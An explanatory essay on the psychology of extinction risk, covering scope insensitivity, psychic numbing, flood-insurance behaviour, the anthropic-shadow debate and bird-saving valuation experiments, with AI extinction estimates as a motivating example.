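# Why extinction risk is hard to think about: scope insensitivity, psychological distance and the treatment of AI risk in the news

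## What has to be explained, and the terms used

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die, from any cause, within a stated period. The cause may be natural, such as an asteroid, or human-made, such as a war, an engineered disease or an artificial intelligence (AI) that its developers cannot control. Since the 1960s, psychiatrists, psychologists and historians have asked why people who accept that a catastrophe could end humanity seem to think about it so little. Most of the early work concerned nuclear war, and AI is a more recent case.

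In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Joe Wiggins (2026), who writes about the psychology of investing, asks readers to imagine a breakthrough in nuclear power that gives the whole world cheap and abundant energy. It also has a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it. Yet similar figures for AI have become a normal part of public debate without provoking anything like that reaction. His example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If the yearly chance stays constant, that is more than 1% a year, compared with about 0.2% a year for the imagined power source.

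The comparison is a thought experiment, not a survey, and Wiggins's two cases differ in more than the feelings they provoke. Readers have to take the 10% for the power source as given, whereas the figure for AI is one researcher's opinion, which they may reject. Wiggins acknowledges that some people are unconcerned because they find the claims preposterous. The decision about the power source is also still open, while companies over which most readers have no say are already developing AI. The difference in reaction could therefore come from feeling, belief or control, and the comparison cannot show which.

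### Terms

Extinction is a narrower term than catastrophe. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be extinction, because some people would survive. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A programmer who says her p(doom) is 10% may be including futures in which people are still alive, and she has probably not said by when. Her number is therefore not directly comparable with Hubinger's, which is about everyone dying within ten years.

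Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, means valuing a problem about the same even when the number affected changes greatly. Someone who would give £20 to an appeal for one flooded village, and the same £20 to an appeal for a hundred, is insensitive to scope. Experiments have found the same pattern with birds, lakes and human lives. Psychological distance is how far away an event seems in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. A dental operation next year, for example, is easier to put out of mind than one tomorrow morning.

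A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives quick and usually good enough answers. People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, for example, flying seems more dangerous, although the accident rate has hardly changed. People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky something is by the feeling it provokes. Wiggins's argument relies mainly on the affect heuristic. He observes that the word "nuclear" makes people think of bombs and reactor meltdowns, while many people think of AI as something that makes everyday life a little easier.

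### From Hiroshima to 2008

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb and published his study of them, *Death in Life*, in 1968. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) gives a historian's account of the theory he developed from it. Lifton first used the phrase "psychic numbing" for the way survivors had managed to carry on, then extended it to everyone who lives under the threat of nuclear war. He argued that people ordinarily come to terms with their own deaths because they expect to live on through their children, their works or nature itself. Nuclear annihilation would take these away too. In his view, people cannot face that loss, so they deaden their feelings about what they know and go about their business. In Columbia University's interview *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he added that this would have happened even without official efforts to calm the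 public. Later psychologists used the phrase more narrowly, for the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, which is easier to measure.

Boyer found the theory of numbing suggestive but too blunt to explain the history. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and soon the subject dropped off the list. A student peace group that had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions disbanded in 1964, when only 25 turned up. If numbing is a constant response to the bomb, it cannot by itself explain such a large change in six years, so Boyer looked for what else had changed. Treaties gave an appearance of progress and the Cold War thawed, so some loss of fear was rational, even though the arsenals kept growing. Bomb tests moved underground and out of the news. Civilian nuclear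 power received glowing publicity. Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject that ordinary citizens could not follow.

By the mid-1980s concern had revived, and psychologists had many surveys to work with. The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She begins by comparing the average American citizen, who faces the possibility of nuclear war, to a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend speaks of her death mostly in the abstract, seldom worries, joins no organisation and goes on with her normal life, because she believes that nothing she does will change the odds.

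Respondents in Pittsburgh told interviewers that the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes was one in three, on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet the typical adult worried little about nuclear war, though Fiske remarks that most people would be considerably upset by a medical diagnosis with comparable odds. The probabilities come from two local samples; national polls recorded only that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years.

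Fiske's most useful step was to separate people's beliefs, feelings and actions about nuclear war. People expected utter destruction, but their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more ruined cities than dead or injured people. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, spoke almost entirely of human misery. People reported fear when an interviewer asked, but otherwise seldom thought about nuclear war. Although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, "Most people do nothing", as Fiske puts it. They wrote no letters, signed no petitions and gave no money.

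*The Day After*, a television film that showed the aftermath of a nuclear war in concrete detail, gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. It was broadcast in November 1983, and dozens of studies measured its effects. People thought more about nuclear war for some weeks, including people who had not watched, probably because of the publicity around the film. They became more pessimistic about their chances of survival, and some worried more. Their policy preferences and their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was did not change.

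After the Cold War, this line of research became fragmented. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and two colleagues, including Fiske (2026), screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles, many of them one-off studies by researchers who did not form a coherent field. The nuclear evidence is therefore richest for one decade, and mostly for one country.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, extended the question from nuclear war to extinction in general. He reviewed errors of judgment documented in experiments and asked how they would affect thinking about global catastrophe. Human extinction has never happened, so people may underestimate the risk, much as residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. People who like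 a technology may also overlook its dangers. In one experiment, information about a technology's benefits changed people's view of its risks, and information about its risks changed their view of its benefits, although the two were not logically connected.

Yudkowsky added his own claim that deaths on the scale of 500 million, and especially human extinction, seem to trigger a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He argued that this happens because people evaluate descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction includes the death of one's own family, friends and city, but people associate the phrase with novels, prophecy and philosophy books, and respond to it as they would to those. He called this only an anecdotal observation, and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the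 psychology of existential risk.

### Four explanations

These writers offer at least four different accounts of why people seem so calm, and they often run them together.

People may accept that the danger is real, and even think it very likely, but feel no emotion about it because it is abstract, remote or too large to take in. Lifton and Wiggins both hold a version of this view. If it is right, making the danger vivid should make people worry more without changing their estimate of its probability. *The Day After* had roughly this effect, although it faded within weeks.

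People may not worry about extinction because they think the chance is negligible. If so, numbing and psychological distance aren't needed to explain their lack of worry. We would then expect people's estimates of the risk to be low, and those who give higher estimates to worry more. Survey estimates are weak evidence of what people believe, because respondents who have never considered the question will often give a number to oblige the interviewer.

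People may fail to act because they see nothing they can do. Fiske took this possibility more seriously than most. Antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in that they had nuclear war constantly in mind and believed citizens could prevent it. Most people did not believe they could prevent it, and Fiske argued that if they were right, their inaction was not irrational, however terrible the event. On this account, a believable course of action should rouse people more than additional fear would. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave activists much the same advice, on the grounds that their frightening tactics had numbed many people.

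Or they may have no occasion to discuss it. A newspaper needs an event to report, and an investor needs a trade that pays. In the late 1960s the columnist Stewart Alsop, whom Boyer quotes, described "something like a conspiracy of silence" about nuclear war. People can also stay silent because others do. Yudkowsky cites the experiments of Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported the smoke only 38% of the time, and a person seated with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In a population like this, many people would be privately worried and think that others were not.

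The explanations can all hold at once, and one may cause another. For example, a person who sees no remedy may stop thinking about the danger, and a danger that nobody mentions may come to seem unlikely. To tell the explanations apart, a study needs separate questions about how likely people think extinction is, how much it worries them, what they think they could do about it and how often the subject comes up, because a single question about "concern" combines all four.

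### Telling a bias from a low estimate

Lack of worry is not by itself evidence of a bias. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a million, and never thinks about it, is being consistent. Yudkowsky listed biases that could affect people's judgment of the risk, but he also warned against accusing anyone of a psychological error before showing that they have their facts wrong. Researchers can't check the estimates against past outcomes, as they would a weather forecaster's, because there is no record of human extinctions.

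They can test whether people's judgments are consistent. If the same people reacted very differently to two dangers that they themselves rated alike in probability, deaths and what anyone could do about them, that would be good evidence of bias. The cancer comparison almost meets this standard, but a patient can usually seek treatment, and one person's death differs from a war that kills nearly everyone.

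A second sign would be that people value a rescue about equally whether it saves a thousand lives or a billion, provided that the chance of success and the cost stay fixed. Otherwise, similar values may only mean that respondents doubt a billion lives can be saved. A third sign would be answers that shift with something irrelevant to the danger, such as the format in which respondents are asked for a probability. Such shifts show that people have no settled estimate, but not which answer is nearer the truth.

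A bias can also make extinction seem more likely than it is. Vivid detail makes a scenario more persuasive, although every added detail makes it less probable. Yudkowsky describes two groups of professional analysts. One estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. Films about hostile machines may make extinction from AI seem more likely in the same way.

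Most people who study these dangers are worried about them, and this can bias their research. Fiske cautioned her colleagues against assuming that everyone else felt the same urgency and had suppressed it. Clinicians did report deep fear of nuclear war in some patients, but those patients were not typical of the public. In a survey, a person who has buried such a fear may give the same answers as someone who never had it.

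## Theory: judging a risk that nobody has lived through

People learn how dangerous something is from their own experience or from what others tell them, but neither works well for judging the risk of extinction. Psychologists have found that these two ways of learning push judgments about rare events in opposite directions.

### Learning from experience and from description

A parent who reads about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learns that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor knows the same figure, but she has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to suggest why parents and doctors can disagree about a vaccine.

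In one study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. In one choice, a student could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making the choice that counted. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked. Each percentage comes from just 25 students, but the difference went in the predicted direction for all six pairs of gambles in the study.

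The students who clicked usually stopped too soon, typically after about 15 draws from the two buttons combined. Across the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the example above, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones, which reduces the weight given to a rare event because it is seldom among the latest draws.

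The students who read the odds behaved as prospect theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this psychological theory of risky choice in 1979. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In prospect theory, people instead multiply each outcome by a decision weight, which is larger than the probability when the probability is small and smaller when it is large. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, so a weight measures how much an outcome influences a decision, not how likely the person thinks it is. Someone could put the chance of a disaster at 5% and still act as if it were zero.

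Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap comes from bad luck in sampling. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people with few draws simply tend to miss the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013), who recount this argument in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than this explains. The dispute matters less for extinction, because nobody's sample contains a case.

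Even a lifetime without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so most people who live with that risk for 50 years will not experience it. Someone who starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should still give the higher figure a 39% chance after 50 years without a disaster. The minority who experience a danger such as a house fire can warn their neighbours, but an extinction leaves nobody to give a warning.

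Describing the risk of extinction may not make up for people's lack of experience with it. Even if people overweight small probabilities that they read about, they may not overweight a 1% chance of extinction each year. Participants in a laboratory have no reason to doubt the odds, because the experimenter sets them, but a figure for extinction is somebody's estimate, which a reader can reject. The laboratory gambles also involve small sums, which are very different from the death of everyone.

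The distinction helps to explain Wiggins's comparison between AI and an imaginary power source with a 10% chance of killing everyone. His readers know the power source only from a description that includes the odds. But many of them use AI every day, and each harmless use adds to their experience of nothing terrible happening, even though it is very little evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

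### Flood insurance before and after a flood

American homeowners deciding whether to insure against floods can draw on both experience and description. Official maps show each house's flood zone, and the highest-risk zones make up the "100-year flood plain", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Many communities also have decades of flood records. Even so, according to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, relatively few people in flood-prone areas have bought insurance voluntarily.

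In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Justin Gallagher (2013) compared insurance purchases with 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The proportion of homeowners with flood insurance rose by as much as 9% in the communities that flooded, then steadily fell. After nine years he could no longer detect any effect. If a community flooded again, the same rise and fall followed.

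A disaster is new evidence, so a sudden rise in concern after one isn't necessarily irrational. But one more flood adds little to decades of records. Gallagher simulated how homeowners would behave if they fully used 50 years of flood history, and the results did not match their actual behavior. A model that gave recent floods more weight than old ones fitted better. Residents may forget older floods, or newcomers may consider only the floods since they arrived. Insurance purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers are at least part of the explanation. An earlier study of a cluster of cancer cases had found that people did seem to use all the evidence. In a summary of his work, Gallagher (2014) notes a difference in timescale, since the cancer cases all occurred within three years while floods are spread over decades.

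Purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community, and it lasted six years. Local stations carried three times as many stories about flooding when a disaster struck their area. Purchases rose just as much when the flooded community had a very different flood history from the viewers' own, so viewers do not seem to have considered how relevant the news was to them.

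Most homeowners pay 30–40% more for flood insurance than the damage the government expects, so some may reasonably decide that it is poor value. Low take-up therefore does not by itself prove that people underestimate floods. But poor value cannot easily explain why take-up rises after a flood and then falls, because a flood barely changes either the premium or the official risk. Gallagher also cites a study that found a similar jump in people's beliefs about risk after earthquakes.

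Homeowners had an official figure for their flood risk, but many acted on it only after a flood and stopped a few years later. Human extinction can have no earlier case for people to learn from, either in their own town or on the news. The nearest substitutes are lesser disasters and narrow escapes. If people respond to those as they do to floods, concern will rise quickly after each one and then fade, whether or not the danger has changed.

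### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by putting one more animal on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Societies can overcome such problems because they see the damage and learn to act together. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that societies don't get the chance to learn from rare global catastrophes. He calls this the tragedy of the uncommons, in an article of that name (Wiener, 2016) and a lecture at the University of Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of the lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, lists three causes of neglect: the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

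The unavailability heuristic, the reverse of the availability heuristic, is the tendency to treat a danger as unlikely because no example comes to mind. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the writer Bryan Walsh, who says that no human has seen an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, so people treat the threat as unreal regardless of the science. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have caused catastrophes, but too long ago for anyone to remember.

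This explanation has a weakness, because people can also draw examples from films and novels, which show plenty of people dying in global catastrophes. Nor does rarity always lead to neglect. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of deaths from various causes, and people severely overestimated the rare ones. To predict neglect of extinction, the theory needs the further assumption that fictional examples do not count, or that they make the danger itself seem fictional. Yudkowsky's remark about novels and prophecy is a version of that assumption.

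Mass numbing is psychic numbing in its narrower sense, which experiments can test. Underdeterrence concerns the law and incentives. Courts discourage companies from taking risks by making them pay for the harm they cause. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be no courts or claimants. Lipsitch (2016) argues that there can be rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as less probable than they are, and calls the resulting lack of protection a form of market failure. He suggests new regulation or compulsory liability insurance. On this account, a company's directors may estimate a danger correctly and still do too little, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

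Nuclear deterrence shows how a risk can be hard to judge when a technology is useful and nobody has experienced its failure. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more damaging if they do happen. The chance that deterrence fails soon may be fairly low, but if countries rely on it forever, it will fail. Until then, every peaceful year looks like evidence that it works.

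Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early is that people cannot learn from a catastrophe of this kind afterwards. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since people are uncertain about many things and can correct their mistakes. He adds that precautions need careful analysis because they can bring catastrophic risks of their own. He notes that the public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but experts worry more about these rare risks. The difference between experience and description could account for this. An expert on asteroids has no more experience of extinction than anyone else, but has read far more descriptions of how it might happen.

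### The survivorship argument

Lack of experience may mislead ordinary people, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that millions of years of geological records mislead statisticians too. Scientists estimate the chance of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption from how often one has happened, but they can only examine the past of a planet on which observers survived. The paper concludes that the estimates are systematically too low for any catastrophe that could have prevented observers from existing.

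Imagine 1,000 planets with life on them. In a given period, each has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the 500 that do. Someone could later study the rocks on those 550 planets, but they would find an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%. The true chance, 50%, was 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the proportion of survivors who find one in their past is PQ/(1−P+PQ). As Q approaches zero, this proportion does too, even if P is high. Ćirković and colleagues say people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the chance of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

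An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), applied the same reasoning to the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the mass extinction that led to humans, so we should not treat that impact as typical of what asteroids do.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), he argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. The 9% is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the chance of an eruption is 50%. Real scientists instead know how many eruptions there have been and want to work out the chance.

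A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find exactly one eruption. The probability of that record is about 39% if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, but only about 0.5% if the chance is one in two. In either case, the survivors had a 10% chance of living through the eruption. Multiplying both probabilities by 10% doesn't change their ratio, so the record is still about 70 times as likely under the lower chance. The survivors can therefore use the frequency they observe, as they could with tosses of a biased coin.

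Planets where eruptions are frequent and deadly rarely have survivors, so survival over a long time is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas says that the survivorship argument correctly allows for survivors tending to see few eruptions, but leaves out the scarcity of survivors on dangerous planets, and that the two effects cancel out.

Thomas tests the idea that one's own survival should affect how one judges a risk by imagining a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's past and whose own planet is in no danger. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, whereas Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. But both know how many eruptions there were and that life survived them, so Thomas sees no reason for them to disagree about the risk. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, but he worried that he might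 have missed something, because so many clever people accepted the argument he opposed.

Some of the survivorship argument remains. Survivors do tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true chance would suggest, and someone who has strong independent evidence of a high chance should expect this. Thomas acknowledges that his full analysis depends on choices about how to reason from facts about who and where one is, which philosophers dispute. Even without any survivorship effect, a record of no catastrophes probably underestimates the chance, because zero is the lowest figure possible. A thousand tails in a row probably underestimates a coin's chance of heads in the same way, but anyone who watched would still be right to conclude that heads is very unlikely.

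### Is a base rate of zero evidence of safety?

Sceptics about extinction risk often argue that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero and any estimate should start there. If Thomas is right, this argument is respectable, and pointing out that nobody could have observed an extinction does not answer it.

The evidence from past survival is strongest for natural dangers. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who found that our species' survival for about 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. They worried that survivorship might distort the result and tried to correct for it, but Thomas argues that no correction is needed. Someone who never thinks about asteroids because humanity has survived them for so long is reasoning well.

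The argument is much weaker for dangers that people have only recently created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. At the same annual risk, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving the first five years of a new technology, so surviving those years would be almost no evidence that the technology was safe. Humanity's survival over the 200,000 years before these inventions cannot supply the missing evidence, because the inventions did not exist then.

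A short record doesn't make a high estimate right, because it is compatible with a 1% yearly risk and with one a thousand times smaller. Any estimate therefore has to rest mostly on arguments about how the technology might kill everyone and what would stop it. People who find those arguments unconvincing can reasonably settle on a low estimate. They may look just like people who have never considered the danger because they have never seen anything like it. One way to tell them apart would be to ask whether they are equally unconcerned about new technologies and natural hazards, and why.

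### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger provokes strong emotions, people pay attention to how bad the outcome would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. This error should make people too frightened of catastrophes. Sunstein's evidence includes experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and the public reaction to abandoned waste dumps and anthrax. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans gave up flying and bought gas masks. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003), he says that people are often far more worried about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in their daily lives.

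According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may value eliminating two dreaded risks almost equally even when one is at least 20 times as likely as the other. This probability neglect leads them to pay far too much to remove the less likely one. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so if badness were enough to cause probability neglect, people would be terrified of even a tiny chance of it.

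Sunstein's account depends on strong emotion, however, which extinction may not provoke. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he describes the opposite error, in which people neglect a possible disaster until something reminds them that such disasters happen. He thinks the availability heuristic can then be the solution, because people who focus on the worst case try to avoid it. On this view, the same person could ignore extinction for years and then overreact after one vivid warning. The American Economic Association (2016) similarly summarises behavioural research as showing that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes neglect them entirely.

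A theory that allows for both reactions explains little unless it predicts which one will occur. Sunstein's version predicts that vivid, frightening detail will increase worry whatever the odds. The effects of *The Day After* partly support this, since some people worried more without thinking nuclear war was any more likely. But fear should also make people want more protection, and the film did not change their policy preferences.

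A better test would describe extinction vividly to some people and drily to others, and vary the stated probability within each group. If Sunstein is right, people who read the vivid description should worry almost as much about a 0.1% chance as about a 10% chance. People who read the dry one should respond more to the difference in probability, even if they worry less overall.

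## Experiments on the number of lives at stake

People may stay calm about a danger because they think it is unlikely or because they fail to grasp how many would die. Experimenters have tested the second explanation by changing only the number of lives at stake in a story. The best-known test, funded by an oil company, was about birds.

### Birds in oil ponds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the government to claim for more than lost fishing and recreation. That year an appeals court widened the scope for claims based on the value people place on nature they do not use. This value has no market price because nobody buys or sells it. Contingent valuation estimates it with a survey in which respondents read about a public good, such as a cleaner lake, and say what they would pay for it. According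 to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, the method measures the value people place on things simply because they exist.

Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether the answers could be trusted. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. All of them read that migrating waterfowl were dying in open ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that a proposed rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. Each shopper saw only one figure for the number of birds killed each year. About a third read 2,000, a third 20,000 and a third 200,000. The shoppers then wrote down the most their household would pay each year, in higher prices, for nets that would prevent the deaths.

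On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The median was $25 in every group. Answers varied so much that the $8 difference between the first and last groups could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is about −$21 to +$37). Even a $37 increase would add less than half to the original $80, for a hundred times as many birds.

The team ran a second experiment, asking 1,607 shoppers about paying for response centres that would limit the damage from either small oil spills only or all spills. Those who named their own sum offered more for the centres that covered only small spills. The form of the question had a much larger effect than the number of spills. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34% agreed, but only 3% of the people who named their own sum offered at least that much.

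Exxon stood to gain from a finding that such surveys are unreliable. In the second edition (2010), Kevin Boyle, an economist on the team, writes that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges recalls that Exxon sent round a list of research ideas and that its staff gave "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". He also says he expected the bird survey to pass the test.

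The design raises other doubts. The team discarded 29% of the answers about birds, mostly because people gave no figure or rejected the premise, but reports that cleaning the data in other ways made no real difference. More seriously, each questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. The share was "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. Shoppers who went by the percentages would have seen a small problem in every case.

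In early trials, many people had also tried to guess what a scheme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, so the team added a sentence to discourage this. Anyone who still guessed the cost would have given much the same answer in every group, because the ponds need the same nets no matter how many birds land there.

### Pricing a mental picture

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) offers a psychological explanation. The story probably makes people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, unable to escape, and the sum they name expresses how strongly they feel about that picture. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the sum hardly changes.

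Kahneman and Ritov showed descriptions of 37 public problems to 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum. Some visitors said how much they would pay towards a solution. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for the solution, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems came out in much the same order on all four questions, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kahneman and colleagues conclude, partly from this result, that the dollar answers mostly express liking or concern. The result suggests this but does not prove it, since people could sensibly pay more for what they consider important.

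People also neglect quantity when no money is involved. They later judge a painful experience largely by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole experience seem less bad, even though it contains more pain.

Other studies of public goods found similar results. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. A laboratory study found that a tenfold increase in the number of lives saved had no effect on what people would pay.

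People do sometimes respond to quantity. In another experiment, Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species in a coastal reserve had declined, and varied the percentage. People were willing to contribute more when the decline was larger, but the extra amount was about the same for popular and unpopular species. If they had valued each animal and multiplied by the number lost, a larger decline should have added more for a species they loved. They seem instead to have treated the size of the decline as a separate reason to be sad, added to their feelings about the species.

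### How large should the response be?

Defenders of contingent valuation, among them the economist Richard Carson, replied that poorly designed surveys produce some of the scope insensitivity and that ordinary economics can explain some of the rest. Households have limited incomes, and a second clean lake may be worth less to someone who already has one. Kahneman and colleagues think the sums are too small for income to matter much, since a household that will pay $80 can usually afford another $20. They add that in several studies, reminding people of the alternatives, such as other lakes, barely changed the answers people gave.

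Carson and Robert Mitchell did find that people offered more when the risk was larger, in a study of chlorinated drinking water. Kahneman and colleagues report that a 600-fold increase in the risk raised the average payment about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Carson's group also asked about pollution in the harbour at Los Angeles, and people offered more to help four species than to help two. Kahneman and colleagues object that the two species were obscure fish, while the four included the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle, so people may have cared more about the birds.

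The disagreement is fairly clear from these descriptions, though they come from Carson's opponents. Those opponents accept that people sometimes pay more when more is at stake, but deny that a fourfold increase in payment is a sensible response to 600 times the risk.

Payments shouldn't be expected to rise in exact proportion to the number of birds, because at $80 for 2,000 birds, a household would have to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000, which few could afford. Critics have proposed a less demanding test. One group says what it would pay to clean lake A, another what it would pay to clean lake B once A is clean, and a third what it would pay for both. After allowing for the money already spent, the first two sums should add up to the third. Surveys can fail this test badly. In one, people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked about that alone. When they first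 set a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, they gave the coast 29 cents.

A reader commenting on *scope insensitivity*, a post by Yudkowsky, questions whether saving more birds should be worth more. If a habitat can support only a limited number of birds, 50 survivors will soon breed until they fill it, so saving 5,000 may do little more lasting good. This is a fair point about a bird population, but it does not apply to people, because later births do not compensate those who died.

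### Refugee camps and research grants

The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues asked similar questions about human lives in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1996). They started from an old finding about the senses, that a second candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but an extra candle among a hundred is hard to notice. They suspected that people judge the value of saving lives in the same way, relative to the size of the disaster. They called this psychophysical numbing, to distinguish it from the emotional numbness that Lifton had described in survivors.

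In the first experiment, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small country with aid to give. One programme would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera in a camp of 11,000, and another would save the same number in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 on which a positive score favoured the refugees. The programme for the smaller camp scored 0.45 on average and the one for the larger camp −0.20. When later asked to compare the camps directly, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger.

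In the second experiment, 162 students considered whether to send a plane carrying a water purifier that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

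In the third experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity with $10 million to give to a medical institution. They stated how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve the money. One disease killed 15,000 people a year, another 160,000 and another 290,000. About two thirds of the students required the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Within this group, the median requirement rose from 9,000 lives to 60,000 and then to 100,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, and their median was only 100 lives.

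The students seldom explained their preference for the small camp by saying that aid might cause riots in a large one or that disease would spread there again, though either reason could make the preference sensible. In the second experiment, they also favored small camps just as strongly when nearly everyone in the large camps already had clean water, which would make riots less likely.

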